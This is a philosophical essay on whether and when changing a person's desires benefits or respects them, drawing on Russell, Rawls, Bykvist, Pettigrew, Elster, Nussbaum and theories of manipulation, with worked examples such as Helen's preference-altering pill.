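The Stoic philosopher Epictetus advised people to want things to happen as they do happen, instead of asking for them to happen as they want. If everyone managed this, the actual course of events would satisfy every desire, so all desires would be compossible and Russell's problem would disappear. People would also have less conflict if they wanted nothing at all, but Epictetus's advice would leave them with desires to satisfy. It should therefore appeal even to someone who thinks people benefit from having their desires satisfied, not just from avoiding frustration.

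*The Desire Machine* uses a similar idea to object to desire-based theories of well-being. It imagines a machine that alters your brain so that you want everything that actually happens, including injustice. Nothing frustrates you any more, but you also stop trying to change anything and become lethargic. The paper argues that small steps lead us to the machine, because if it is better to have desires that are easy to satisfy, it must be best to have desires that are already satisfied.

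The paper's solution is that desires can be *fitting* or unfitting, much as it is fitting to fear something that could harm us. The more fitting a desire is, the more its satisfaction adds to a person's well-being. It isn't fitting to want injustice, so people in the machine gain little from having that desire satisfied. But then what is good for someone no longer depends only on what she wants. The solution also doesn't help with Irene, because wanting a garden isn't unfitting. Even if that wish were only half as fitting as her wish to be a pianist, satisfying it would add 3 to her well-being, while her unsatisfied wish to play would add nothing.

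The Stoics had a different answer to the charge of lethargy. They held that only our own judgements and choices are fully up to us, and that living well depends on these alone. We can still pursue health or a career as things worth choosing, as long as our happiness doesn't depend on getting them. Cicero reports a Stoic comparison with an archer who most wants to do everything he can to shoot straight, and who can achieve that even if a gust of wind carries his arrow wide.

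Irene could follow this advice without taking the pill. She could want to practise well and play as beautifully as she can, and not mind much whether anyone hires her. This desire is much easier to satisfy than her old one, but she would still spend her days at the piano. It also seems wiser, since a concert career depends so much on agents, critics and luck. Perhaps the best defence of Epictetus is that he can be read as telling people to care most about the part of their projects that depends on them, which doesn't require settling for less.

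The defence is less convincing when we care about something besides our own conduct. A mother with a sick child wants him to live, not only to nurse him well. Epictetus advised parents to remind themselves, when they kiss their child, that the child is mortal, so that they won't be distressed if the child dies. A mother who followed this advice perfectly would avoid a terrible frustration, but many people would think she had stopped loving her child in the way a mother should.

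### Rawls's bare persons

In *Social unity and primary goods*, the American philosopher John Rawls objected to the attitude people would have towards themselves if they thought only about overall satisfaction. He imagined a society whose members all rank people's lives by the same function, *w* = *u*(*x*, *y*), where *x* is a person's circumstances, such as her possessions and opportunities, *y* is her own features, including her abilities and desires, and *w* is her overall satisfaction. People can raise *w* by changing either *x* or *y*. On this view, since Irene can't get a concert career by changing *x*, she should change *y* and become a gardener.

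Rawls called people who think of themselves in this way *bare persons*. They aren't committed to any particular idea of a good life, are "ready to consider any new convictions and aims", and will even give up their attachments and loyalties if they can expect more satisfaction overall. The economist Kenneth Arrow, whose version of the ranking Rawls was discussing, had worried that it denies people's individuality. Rawls agreed, and thought that real citizens don't share such a ranking. For example, people who love nature and quiet contemplation may look with distaste on people who love risk and rivalry, and each group judges the other's life by its own values.

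Rawls still expected people to make some of their desires easier to satisfy. In the same essay, he compared someone content with milk, bread and beans with someone who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. He denied that the person with expensive tastes has a claim to a larger income, because citizens can adjust their tastes to the means they can reasonably expect. But he asked them to do this to live within a fair share, not to reach the highest place in a ranking, and they can decide for themselves which aims to keep.

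A utilitarian could reply that the pill would make Irene better off but that she needn't take it. Heathwood makes a similar point about a "Brand-New Life", in which you get a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you now, and a drug that will make you want them all. He believes he would be better off in this life if it satisfied more of his desires, but he wouldn't choose it and doesn't think refusing would be irrational. He leaves open what would make refusing rational, but he welcomes Parfit's arguments that rational people need not aim above all at what is best for themselves.

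These judgements are difficult to keep apart, as Dietz shows in discussing an example from the philosopher Dale Dorsey. An athlete dreams of Olympic-quality achievements and can expect mixed success. A pill would make him want only to be competent at shuffleboard, which he could easily manage. Dorsey allows that the pill might increase the athlete's well-being, but thinks it would be a "terrible tragedy" to be content with so little. Dietz replies that if we think it would be a tragedy, we surely think that the athlete would be worse off.

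The political philosopher Brian Barry gave a better reply to Rawls in *Utilitarianism and Preference Change* (1989), because he didn't concede that the pill would be a benefit. As Dietz explains, Barry thought that Rawls had misinterpreted the claim that satisfying desires is good. The claim more plausibly means that it is good for people to get what they actually want, not that they should have as many satisfied desires as possible. Barry suggested that someone could be "in favor of making desires satisfied, but neutral about making satisfied desires". A utilitarian with this view has no reason to give Irene the pill, and needn't think of her as a bare person.

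This reply also has problems. If new satisfied desires never benefit us, it is hard to explain why a friend does us good by introducing us to a hobby. Dietz adds that it is hard to explain why death would be bad for a carefree teenager who has no significant desires about the distant future. A school would get little guidance from the existing desires of very young children, whose upbringing mattered so much to Russell.

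Barry's reply weakens Russell's argument too. When the two duellists made peace, the number of desires they could satisfy together rose from two to four. But two of those four were new, since each man had come to want the other to live. If we count only the desires they started with, every outcome satisfies two, including peace. On that count, peace is better only if each man wanted to live more than he wanted the other dead.

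That is probably true of most people who hate each other. If so, they have a reason to become friends even on Barry's view, because friendship will help them get what they already want most. Similarly, it is worth teaching the boy with twelve chocolates to share because his eleven companions already want chocolate, whether or not his new generosity adds anything to the total. But Irene's wish to be a pianist doesn't stop anyone else from getting what they want, so there is no such reason to take it away.

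## By whose preferences should a change of preferences be judged?

We can't settle whether Irene's pill would be good for her by asking what she prefers, because the answer depends on whether we ask before or after she takes it. The difficulty is clearest in someone whose life is already going well. Helen is a barrister in London who enjoys both her work and the city. She could instead take a pill that would make her love farming, and move to a sheep farm in Wales. Suppose she rates the two lives as follows:

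| | London life | Farm life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By her present preferences | 10 | 4 |
| By her changed preferences | 3 | 9 |

Each life is better when judged by the preferences that go with it. Before the pill, Helen thinks she would lose 6 units by moving, but afterwards she would think she had gained 6.

The preferences a person would have in one life can also favor a different life. In *Prudence for changing selves*, the philosopher Krister Bykvist (2006) imagines someone who knows that he will prefer being single if he marries, and being married if he stays single.

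### Present or later preferences?

If we go by Helen's present preferences, she should stay in London, since 10 is more than 4. This rule seems natural because she is the one choosing and these are her preferences. But Pettigrew (2018) objects in *Choosing for Changing Selves* that it makes her current self a tyrant, because she could give up a present value only if doing so served her present values. Under this rule, a man who despises foreigners would have no reason to work abroad, even if he would get over his contempt there.

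The rule also protects Helen less than it seems to, because anyone who changes her desires also changes the standard for judging the change. Suppose someone slips the pill into her tea. The next morning, her present preferences are those in the second row of the table, and judged by them, she should move to Wales and refuse any antidote.

If we go by Helen's later preferences instead, she should take the pill, since 9 is more than 3. For simple tastes this is clearly the right approach. Pettigrew's brother hated broccoli and saw no point in learning to like it, because then he would end up eating it, and he hated it. The joke works because what matters is whether he will enjoy the broccoli when he eats it. He wants to enjoy his food both before and after the change, and only the foods he enjoys would differ. It is harder to find something Helen wants both before and after, unless it is to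 get whatever she wants at the time.

Later preferences can also favour choices that seem plainly wrong. In another of Pettigrew's cases, Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. But if she conceives now, she will come to love that particular child and prefer having had him to having had any other. Her later preferences would favour not having waited, but surely she should wait.

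Besides, Helen's later preferences depend on what she does. If she stays in London without taking the pill, she will keep her present preferences and be glad she stayed, but if she moves, she will be glad she moved. The advice to do what she will later be glad of therefore doesn't help her choose, and for Bykvist's bachelor it rules out both options.

Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, finds a similar problem in the idea that a person's actual preferences determine which life is better. He imagines a philosopher choosing between a teaching post in Oxford and a career as a folk fiddler in Sweden, who would come to prefer whichever life he chose. On this view, the Oxford life is better for him only if he goes to Oxford. He would therefore have to know which life he was going to choose before he could work out which was better, so the comparison couldn't help him decide.

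### Letting both sets of preferences count

Perhaps a change is an improvement only if both sets of preferences approve of it. This rule says nothing about Helen, because her two sets disagree. It would at least seem safe to follow when they agree, but Bykvist shows that it isn't. Let a positive number mean that Helen would favour a life, a negative number that she would dislike it, and zero that she would be indifferent to it. Now suppose her ratings are these:

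| | London life | Farm life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By her present preferences | −20 | −20 |
| By her changed preferences | 20 | 20 |

Both sets of preferences rank the two lives equally. But if Helen stays in London, she will detest her life, and if she takes the pill and moves, she will love it. It is hard to believe that the two lives are equally good for her.

Agreement between preferences can even produce a cycle. Suppose Helen could also go to sea. In London she would rank the sea first, London second and the farm last. On the farm she would rank London first, then the farm, then the sea. At sea she would rank the farm first, then the sea, then London. Suppose one life beats another if she would prefer it whichever of the two she was living. London then beats the farm, the farm beats the sea, and the sea beats London. This is the same kind of cycle as the one among the three voters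 choosing a tax, although here every ranking is Helen's.

Bykvist concludes that we should ask only what Helen would think of each life while leading it. In the original table, we compare the 10 at the top left with the 9 at the bottom right, so she should stay in London, though only just. The 3 and the 4 don't matter, because they record what she would think of lives she wasn't leading. In the second table, we compare −20 with 20, so she should take the pill.

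This rule is attractive for choosing between lives, but it makes a change of preferences very easy to justify. If the pill's makers improved it so that Helen would rate the farm at 11, then under this rule she should take it, however little she now cares about sheep. Pettigrew criticises a closely related rule, which judges each moment of a life by the preferences the person has at that moment. He asks what it would mean to value something if we were happy to change our values whenever doing so would get us more of what we then valued.

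Bykvist's partial answer is to apply his rule only to preferences that pass certain tests, such as being rational, autonomous and authentic. These tests would probably exclude a preference caused by a pill in Helen's tea. It is less clear whether they would exclude one caused by a pill she took knowingly. That depends on what makes a preference autonomous, not on the numbers in the table.

Pettigrew's own proposal is to treat a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a committee, and to take a weighted average of their ratings. His main example is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She now rates police work at 3 and conservation at 5. Conservation would leave her values as they are, but police work would make her value conformity more, and she would then rate it at 10. Let *p* be the weight of her present self and 1 − *p* the weight of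 her later self, ignoring her past. Then the two careers score:

- police work: 3*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 7*p*
- conservation: 5*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5

Aneri should join the police if *p* is below 5/7 (about 0.71). So she can have good reason to take a job that will change her, but not if she gives her present values enough weight. The proposal doesn't specify how much weight to give them, and Pettigrew devotes the second half of his book to that question.

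Staying in London scores higher for Helen whatever the weight *p*. If she stays, she will rate her life at 10 both now and later, while moving scores 4*p* + 9(1 − *p*), which is never more than 9. The calculation leaves out the score of 3 that London gets on her changed preferences, because she would never have those preferences if she stayed. If we used both sets of preferences to score both lives, London would score 10*p* + 3(1 − *p*), and she should take the pill whenever *p* was below 1/2. Bykvist rejects this method, and he seems to be right. Otherwise a drug company could make Helen's life in London worse just by inventing a pill that she never took.

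Under a weighted average, an engineer can still justify a change by making the new desire strong enough. Even if Helen's present preferences have nine-tenths of the weight, she should take the pill if it would make her rate farm life above 64. Giving her present preferences all the weight would prevent this, but then her current self again dictates to her future self. Parfit's addict, who has a powerful new craving every morning, presents a similar problem.

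### Comparing strengths across selves

These calculations assume that a rating of 9 after the pill means the same as a rating of 9 before it. Pettigrew explains why this isn't obvious. We can use gambles to measure how strongly Helen wants different things at a given time. We might score the worst outcome she can think of at 0 and the best at 100. If she is indifferent between a farm life for certain and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 60 per cent chance of the worst, the farm life scores 40.

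But 0 and 100 were arbitrary choices. We could double every score in the second row of Helen's original table, so that she rates London at 6 and the farm at 18, and the numbers would describe her changed preferences equally well. Bykvist's rule would then compare 10 with 18 and recommend the pill, even though we had changed only the scale used to describe those preferences.

We might fix the scale by assuming that the worst outcome is equally bad for every self and the best equally good. Pettigrew objects that Helen could then raise the value of a lemon ice cream just by imagining more horrible tortures. Each new worst outcome would become the bottom of the scale and push everything else up. Harsanyi suggested that we imagine being each person in turn and ask which situation we would rather be in. But Helen may find it very hard to imagine caring about sheep, and the larger the change in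 preferences, the harder this is.

Pettigrew's solution is to compare differences. After moving, Helen might judge that she values farm life more than she used to, by exactly as much as she once preferred a London flat with a garden to one without. Two suitable judgements like this are enough to put both rows on one scale. This seems reasonable for someone who clearly remembers what she used to want. But before Helen takes the pill, she can only guess at the comparison, and if the pill also altered her memories, her comparison afterwards could be unreliable.

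Bykvist is less worried, and points out that we often say things like "Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath". He also thinks we can compare some attitudes without a common scale, because favouring a life is better than disliking it, however strong either attitude is. That lets us compare the attitudes in the table with −20 and 20, but it doesn't help with Helen's 10 and 9.

### Changes we can't imagine beforehand

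The American philosopher L. A. Paul raises a different difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She argues that we can't know what some experiences are like until we have had them. Some people love the fruit durian and others loathe it, but nobody can know how it tastes without trying it. Paul thinks becoming a parent is similar. If farming is such an experience, Helen can't fill in the second row of the table before she decides.

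Pettigrew replies that she can treat her future rating as one more thing she is unsure about. Suppose someone is considering adoption and learns that 10 per cent of parents rate being a parent at 10, 60 per cent at 3, and 30 per cent at −12. If he has no reason to think he is unusual, he can expect a rating of 0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8. The figures are invented, but we use the same method for other uncertain outcomes.

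Paul objects that a person who chose this way would be alienated from her own decision, because she would be relying on data about other people instead of her own point of view. Pettigrew answers that she consults the data only because they are evidence about what she herself will value. This seems right, if incomplete. If most people with Helen's tastes were miserable on farms, she would be foolish to ignore this.

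The farmers who took the pill can tell her how highly they rate farming now, which helps her estimate the 9, but they can't tell her whether she should judge the move by that rating or by the 4 she gives it today. Their enthusiasm doesn't settle this, because she would expect it if the pill worked. If the pill were completely new, there would be no such reports.

### What Helen wants to want

Helen may also have views about her own preferences. Perhaps she loves her life in London but thinks it has made her hard and impatient, and wishes she could love a farm. Harry Frankfurt, another American philosopher, thought that being a person involves caring about which of our desires move us to act. If he was right, it seems natural to judge a change in Helen's preferences by her second-order desires, which are her desires about what to desire.

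People's preferences about their own preferences do seem to settle some cases. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value frivolity a little more. He expects to become more like his friend Gail if he spends more time with her. If his wish to change would last, it is hard to see why he shouldn't spend that time with her.

One of Pettigrew's two objections to making this a general rule is that second-order desires often change together with first-order ones. Someone without children may be glad not to want any, and after becoming a parent may be equally glad to want them. We could ask which second-order desires she would like to have, but those third-order desires might change too. A pill for Helen could easily also make her want to be someone who loves farms. A table of her second-order desires would then have the same pattern as the first table,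 because she would favor whichever set of desires she had.

Pettigrew also objects that higher-order desires have no special authority. Someone who enjoys reality television but wishes she preferred Handel could remove the conflict by learning to prefer Handel, or by deciding that there is nothing wrong with reality television. Pettigrew sees no general reason to favor the first remedy. Sometimes the wish to be different is the mistake, as when a girl who loves mathematics has learned to wish that she didn't.

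The young Russell built a theory of goodness on desires of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he tried three definitions of the good in the 1890s. He first defined it as what satisfies desire, and then as what a person wants for its own sake. Under the second definition, no one could want something for its own sake and think it bad, although people seem to do this. In 1897 he settled on the third, that the good is what we desire to desire, which allows a person to have bad desires if she wants not to have them.

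This let Russell condemn a cruel desire apart from its effects, which his 1954 theory does not allow. If we want not to desire other people's suffering, that desire is bad even in a lunatic who harms nobody. But by the same reasoning, someone who made us want to be cruel would make cruelty good.

It also matters who "we" are. If the word refers only to the speaker, one pill could change what is good. If it refers to the whole community, an engineer would have to change many more people, but a government that controlled the schools might try. And the townspeople who want everyone to worship in the same way could outvote the dissenter on both which desires are good and which to satisfy.

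David Lewis revived Russell's theory in 1989, apparently without knowing it was Russell's. In *Dispositional theories of value* he defined a value, roughly, as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. This makes what counts as a value harder to manipulate than in Russell's version, because altering what we value in ordinary conditions needn't alter what we would value in ideal ones. But Lewis recognised that the definition needs an account of who "we" are and which conditions are ideal. A pill that changed our dispositions could change what we would value even under ideal conditions.

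### What Helen would want if she knew the facts

Richard Brandt proposed a test that uses facts instead of higher-order desires. He held that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant information. A desire to farm that depended on believing that lambs never die would probably not survive. So the test is useful against preference engineering that works by deceiving people.

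Full information may not settle whether Helen should take the pill, however, because both sets of her preferences might survive it. Bykvist thinks full information would bring a person's possible selves into agreement when she wants something only on condition that she goes on wanting it. For example, a man who would like to marry may lose interest when he learns that he wouldn't like being married.

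But people don't regard all their desires this way. Someone who wants to be honest wants to stay honest even if she stops caring about honesty. Telling her that she would be a contented liar won't weaken this desire, and may make her more anxious to avoid the change. If Helen thinks of her legal work as a duty to her clients, she may feel the same about it, even if she can accurately picture how happy she would be on the farm.

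Information can also change the person who receives it. Murphy (1999) reports the philosopher Connie Rosati's objection that acquiring enough information to assess different ways of life would transform someone so much that her new desires would have no authority over the person she is now. Helen might have to spend years on a farm to learn what farming is like, and those years might make her a different sort of person, producing the change they were supposed to help her judge.

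A pill could also alter how she responds to facts. A vivid description of lambing at three in the morning might put her off before she takes the pill and delight her afterwards. And some desires don't depend on any belief that information could correct. If Kate's pill makes her want a tree in Sydney to be red for its own sake, she can learn everything about trees and paint and still want it.

We could define ideal desires as those someone would have if she knew what was really worth wanting and cared only about that. No pill could corrupt this standard. But as Bykvist points out, the desires would then be redundant, because we would need to know what was worth wanting before we could say what anyone would ideally desire. Accepting this standard means giving up the view that things are good because people want them.

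### When either of two people could change

Now suppose that Helen is married to Tom, who loves the farm as much as she loves London. They have to live together, and each has a pill. Tom's rates London at 4 and the farm at 10, but his pill would make him rate London at 9 and the farm at 3. If we assume that we can compare their ratings, and score each life by the preferences each of them would then have, the possibilities are as follows:

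| Who changes, and where they live | Helen | Tom | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither, London | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Neither, farm | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Helen, farm | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Tom, London | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Both, London | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Both, farm | 9 | 3 | 12 |

Russell's argument gives Tom and Helen a reason for one of them to change, but no reason to choose either one, because the total is 19 either way. Each one's present preferences favour the other taking a pill, and whoever takes one will be glad afterwards. They may both be happy with the desires they have and know all the facts, so the tests of second-order desires and full information don't settle who should change either.

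Consent may not settle whether Helen or Tom should change, because both may consent. If each secretly takes the pill as a present for the other, Helen will want to live on the farm and Tom will want to live in London. They will have the same quarrel with the sides reversed, and will be worse off than if neither had changed.

If only Helen consents, her consent may make it permissible for her to take the pill, but it doesn't follow that she is the one who should change. She may consent only because she is more generous than Tom, or because she is used to giving way. If a couple always changed whoever was willing, the more stubborn person would always keep his desires.

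Choosing the larger total could be unfair in a similar way. Suppose Helen is more adaptable than Tom, and would rate the farm at 9.5 after her pill. The total would then be larger if she were the one changed, just because she adapts so well. Tom could make sure of this result by cultivating such a strong dislike of cities that his pill would raise his rating of London only to 5. Pettigrew notices a similar possibility within one person, whose present self might change its own ranking to get its way when all her selves are counted.

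Helen and Tom might reasonably toss a coin. They might also consider things the table leaves out, such as how much Helen's clients need her, or whether she gave way the last time they moved. If she did, Tom has a reason to take his pill this time, even if he is less willing than she is.

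## When does changing a person's desires fail to respect that person?

Helen and Tom knew about their pills and could refuse them. Now suppose a tenant called Maria asks her landlord to repair the heating. He could repair it for £2,000. He could refuse and explain why. For example, he might have already offered her a warmer flat at the same rent. Or he could pay a hypnotist £200 to hypnotise her, without her noticing, into enjoying the cold. Assume the hypnosis would work perfectly and do her no harm.

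The landlord would plainly be wronging Maria if he hired the hypnotist instead of repairing the heating. Yet if the good is the satisfaction of desire, hiring the hypnotist looks like the best choice, because Maria ends up content with the temperature either way and the hypnotist leaves the landlord £1,800 to spend on other things.

William James held that we ought to meet any demand unless it conflicts with another. If he was right, Maria's wish for a warm flat is a claim on her landlord. He would meet that claim by repairing the heating, whereas hypnotising her out of the wish would only remove it. He can also respect her wish without satisfying it, since a strong desire may be unreasonable. Rawls said that a compelling desire no more shows that we should satisfy it than a strong conviction shows that it is true. A landlord who explains his refusal may leave Maria colder and more annoyed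 than the hypnotist would, but he treats her as someone who can weigh his reasons and answer them.

Defenders of a preference-based account can reply that Maria surely also wants not to be hypnotised. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call this a *preference-change preference*, a preference about how one's preferences are formed. Counting it helps, but it adds only one more desire to the total, so a large enough saving for the landlord could outweigh it. The hypnotist could also remove it in the same session.

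Brian Barry's view handles the hypnotist better. If what matters is satisfying the desires people already have, the hypnotist does nothing for Maria, who wanted a warm flat. But the view can't explain why persuading her is so much better than hypnotising her, because the landlord who talks her out of wanting the repair doesn't give her a warm flat either. To explain that, we also have to look at how her desire changed.

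### Sour grapes

People's desires can also change in troubling ways when nobody has interfered with them. In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster called preferences like the fox's *adaptive*, meaning that they adjust, without the person intending it, to what he can get. A utilitarian who goes by the fox's preferences sees no loss in keeping him away from the grapes. But the fox dislikes them only because he believes he can't have them, so his dislike is a poor justification for keeping them from him.

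Elster contrasted this with *character planning*, in which someone recognizes that she is frustrated, understands why, and deliberately tries to change what she wants. Irene would be doing this if she took up gardening because she had decided to stop grieving over the piano. If she failed an audition and a month later simply found that she thought concert pianists were vain, her preference would be adaptive.

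Character planning and adaptation often differ in their results too, according to Elster's 1982 essay. People who plan their characters usually try to think better of what they can have, while people like the fox think worse of what they can't. Adaptation also tends to go too far, so people want less than they could get.

Elster tentatively proposed a test. If someone strictly prefers *x* to *y* when one set of options is open to her, she shouldn't strictly prefer *y* to *x* when a different set is open. She may become indifferent between them, because she doesn't need to make fine distinctions among things she can't have, but a reversal is suspicious. He imagined a free civilian who would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, but who, once inside, comes to prefer being a guard even to being free.

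The test catches this case, but it seems too strict. A music lover who goes deaf might spend years learning to love painting, until he prefers galleries to concerts. He has reversed his ranking, but he did it deliberately and for a good reason.

Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, proposed testing instead whether the change leaves a person with coherent preferences. He argued that character planning does and sour grapes does not. The fox still likes ripe, sweet fruit, so his contempt for these grapes doesn't fit his other preferences. The deaf man passes the test because he has changed his reasons for liking things along with his ranking.

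Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argued that Elster never clearly distinguished adaptive preferences from character planning. Elster called adaptation "causal", but planning has causes too. He said adaptation happens behind a person's back, but so does getting hungry, which nobody considers a threat to our independence. He also said that mere drives produce adaptive preferences, while higher-order desires guide character planning. Colburn answered with an example from Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she has a strong second-order desire not to have such disobedient desires. If she suppresses her reluctance, a higher-order desire has shaped a lower one, yet she seems less free than if she had stayed reluctant.

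Colburn argues that adaptive preferences involve *covert influence*. Someone is covertly influenced when the explanation of her preference has to stay hidden from her, because it would stop being the explanation if she knew it. The fox can't think "I despise these grapes because I can't reach them" and go on despising them for that reason. Irene, by contrast, can say exactly why she took up gardening.

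This fits the fox well, but not everyone whose preferences have adapted. A woman may know that she stopped wanting to be a surgeon because no hospital would train her, and still not want to be one. Colburn could say that she must now have other reasons. Perhaps she does, but she may simply have lost interest, and learning why needn't bring it back.

### Being content with little

Elster used adaptive preferences to argue that satisfaction isn't all that matters. Suppose, using invented numbers that follow the pattern Elster described, that some villagers before the Industrial Revolution have modest wants and rate their lives at 10. Factories then raise their incomes, but their hopes rise faster, so they now rate their lives at 8. They wouldn't go back, because the old life would rate only 5 by their new wants. A utilitarian who compares total satisfaction has to say the villagers should have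 stayed as they were, since 10 is more than 8.

Elster thought this was unacceptable. He denied that the smallest loss of welfare always outweighs the largest gain in autonomy, and he didn't want anyone to solve social problems by "issuing vast doses of tranquillisers". His conclusion depends on the villagers' new wants being more their own than the old ones, but they chose neither, and Elster admitted that he had no general account of which wants are autonomous. He also accepted that the search for more goods can eventually become an addiction.

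The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have raised a similar worry about poverty and the position of women. People who have been deprived all their lives may learn to want very little, so their contentment is weak evidence that they have enough. A woman who left school at nine and eats after her husband and sons might say that she has no complaints. If a government shared out food according to how strongly people wanted more, she would get less because she had been treated badly for so long.

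But the philosopher Serene Khader has argued that people who seem to accept deprivation are often still able to think for themselves. Meena may have worked out that demanding an equal share would risk getting her thrown out of the house. If so, she prefers eating last with a home to eating equally without one, which is a sensible preference between two bad options. It doesn't follow that she likes being hungry, or would go on eating last if it were safe to stop.

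Adaptation can also be reasonable when nobody has been treated unjustly. Most boys who want to play football for their country give up the idea when they find out how good the other boys are. If we discounted every preference people had adapted to their options, we would discount most of what adults want. It seems better to ask what someone thinks of a preference when she reflects on it and knows how she came to have it, although Friedman's obedient wife shows that this test isn't perfect.

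When disabled people say that their lives are going badly, others often take this as proof that disability is terrible, but when they say that their lives are going well, the same people may reply that they have adapted to their disability. Nothing they say can then count as evidence that they live well, although they know far more about their lives than their critics do. Dismissing what someone wants in this way can be as disrespectful as ignoring it.

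We can still say that Meena needs more food without calling her irrational. Nussbaum and Khader both appeal to an idea of what any human life needs, such as adequate food, that doesn't depend on what Meena happens to want.

We also don't have to change her desires to help her. Elster observed that if someone wants to do something, and knows that she is free to do it and free not to, necessity didn't shape her desire. So we could give Meena money of her own and a place in an evening class, and see what she does. This enlarges the set of attainable states and leaves her to decide what to want. If she declines the class after a fair trial, we will have much better reason to think she doesn't want it.

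### Three accounts of manipulation

Other people can interfere with a person's desires more directly. Suppose Daniel badly wants to outdo his brother Joe. He checks what Joe earns, bought a house because it was bigger than Joe's, and is miserable whenever Joe does well. Their sister Ruth wants him to stop. She could reason with him, but she could also manipulate him, and philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most of their accounts into three groups.

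On the first account, Ruth manipulates Daniel if her influence *bypasses his reason*. Subliminal messages would do this, if they worked as well as people imagine. But very few tactics bypass reason completely. If Ruth tells Daniel that he is breaking their mother's heart, he may think hard about it, yet a guilt trip is a standard example of manipulation. Expanding the account to include any influence that isn't rational would make it too broad. Someone who dresses smartly for an interview hopes to make a better impression than one suit rationally justifies, and hardly anyone would call this manipulation.

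On a popular variant, manipulation is *hidden* influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum describe it as influencing people in a way they "couldn't easily become aware of". This fits subliminal advertising but not nagging. If Ruth brings up the subject at every family meal until Daniel gives in, he knows what she is doing and why.

The second account, which *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes as the most influential, treats manipulation as *trickery*. Robert Noggle proposed it in 1996, arguing that manipulators try to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for such states. A belief falls short if it is false, and guilt falls short if the person has done nothing wrong. Ruth would be tricking Daniel if she falsely told him that Joe had lost all his money. But nagging is a counterexample to this account too, since she can nag him without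 making him believe or feel anything inappropriate.

Manipulation meant to improve someone's desires raises a further difficulty. Daniel's rivalry with Joe is arguably a faulty desire already, because it makes him miserable over things that do him no harm. If Ruth secretly removed it, his desires would come closer to the ideal, so an account that considers only whether the resulting desires are faulty can't explain what would be wrong with this. Massimo Renzo's account handles this case better. He holds that manipulators interfere with people's efforts to respond to reasons, and that someone can fall short by doing the right thing for the wrong reason. Daniel has good reasons to stop competing with Joe, but if Ruth intervened, he wouldn't be stopping for those reasons.

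On the third account, manipulation is *pressure* too weak to count as coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. The account explains nagging and sulking well, but it doesn't explain how Iago manipulates Othello, since he misleads Othello into believing that his wife is unfaithful without pressuring him. Most writers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one way to manipulate people.

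Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure doesn't explain what the two have in common. Noggle now thinks that both work by inducing mistakes. Someone who gives in to pressure acts against her own better judgement, which is a mistake even if all her beliefs are true. Others, such as Shlomo Cohen, doubt that any definition will cover every case.

We can see without a definition that manipulation can wrong people it doesn't harm. Suppose a woman has left an abusive partner and is tempted to return, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. He may be right to do it. But it would have been better to find another way, which we wouldn't think if harm were the only objection to manipulation. Renzo's explanation is that the friend makes her happiness his aim but doesn't treat her as free to decide whether and how to pursue her own aims.

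Sophie Gibert offers a simpler explanation, that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. If Ruth put a drug in Daniel's coffee, for example, she would violate his right to decide what goes into his body. It is less clear which right she would infringe by nagging him or leaving well-chosen books around his house. Gibert's view would suggest that these aren't serious wrongs, and perhaps they aren't. But if the drug changed what Daniel most cares about, it would be surprising if Ruth's only wrong were putting it in his body without his consent.

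### Does it matter where a desire came from?

Some philosophers hold that how someone acquired a desire affects whether it is really her own. The philosopher Alfred Mele illustrates this with two colleagues. Ann has devoted herself to philosophy after years of thinking about how to live. Beth is just as talented but more easygoing. Their dean wants more work out of Beth, so he has brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values overnight. The next morning, both women want to work all day, and both approve of wanting to.

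Mele thinks Ann's values are her own and Beth's are not. If he is right, we can't tell whether a desire is someone's own from her present state of mind, because the two women's values match. Beth's second-order desires don't help either, since the brainwashers changed those as well. The difference is that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to control and revise what she values, and that she didn't arrange for them to do it.

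John Christman, another American philosopher, proposed a historical test that gives more weight to Beth's own view. Roughly, a desire is not a person's own if they would have resisted its development had they paid attention to the process. Beth would surely have resisted the brainwashers. Because the test depends on Beth's attitude to the process and not only on whether she likes the result, it avoids the difficulty we met with Helen, whose approval after taking her pill proved little.

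But people can also learn not to resist. Friedman's obedient wife might have watched her own training with complete approval. Christman therefore adds that the person's reflection must itself be free of influences that prevent her from thinking clearly about herself. This seems necessary, but we can't apply it without knowing which influences those are, and that is part of what we wanted to use the test to find out.

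A historical view must also avoid implying that nobody's desires are her own, since even Ann's values trace back to things her parents taught her before she could judge them. A plausible reply is that the dean's brainwashers overrode abilities Beth already had, whereas Ann's parents were helping her develop them. If that is the difference, we need a separate account of how adults may shape a child.

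### Children

A three-year-old has desires, and some of them deserve respect. But she has few settled views about how to live, and she can't consent to the upbringing that will give her some. Asking her when she is grown up won't settle whether that upbringing respected her, because people brought up to be devout or competitive often approve of their upbringing as a result of it. Parents can't avoid the problem by leaving her alone, since a neglected child acquires desires too.

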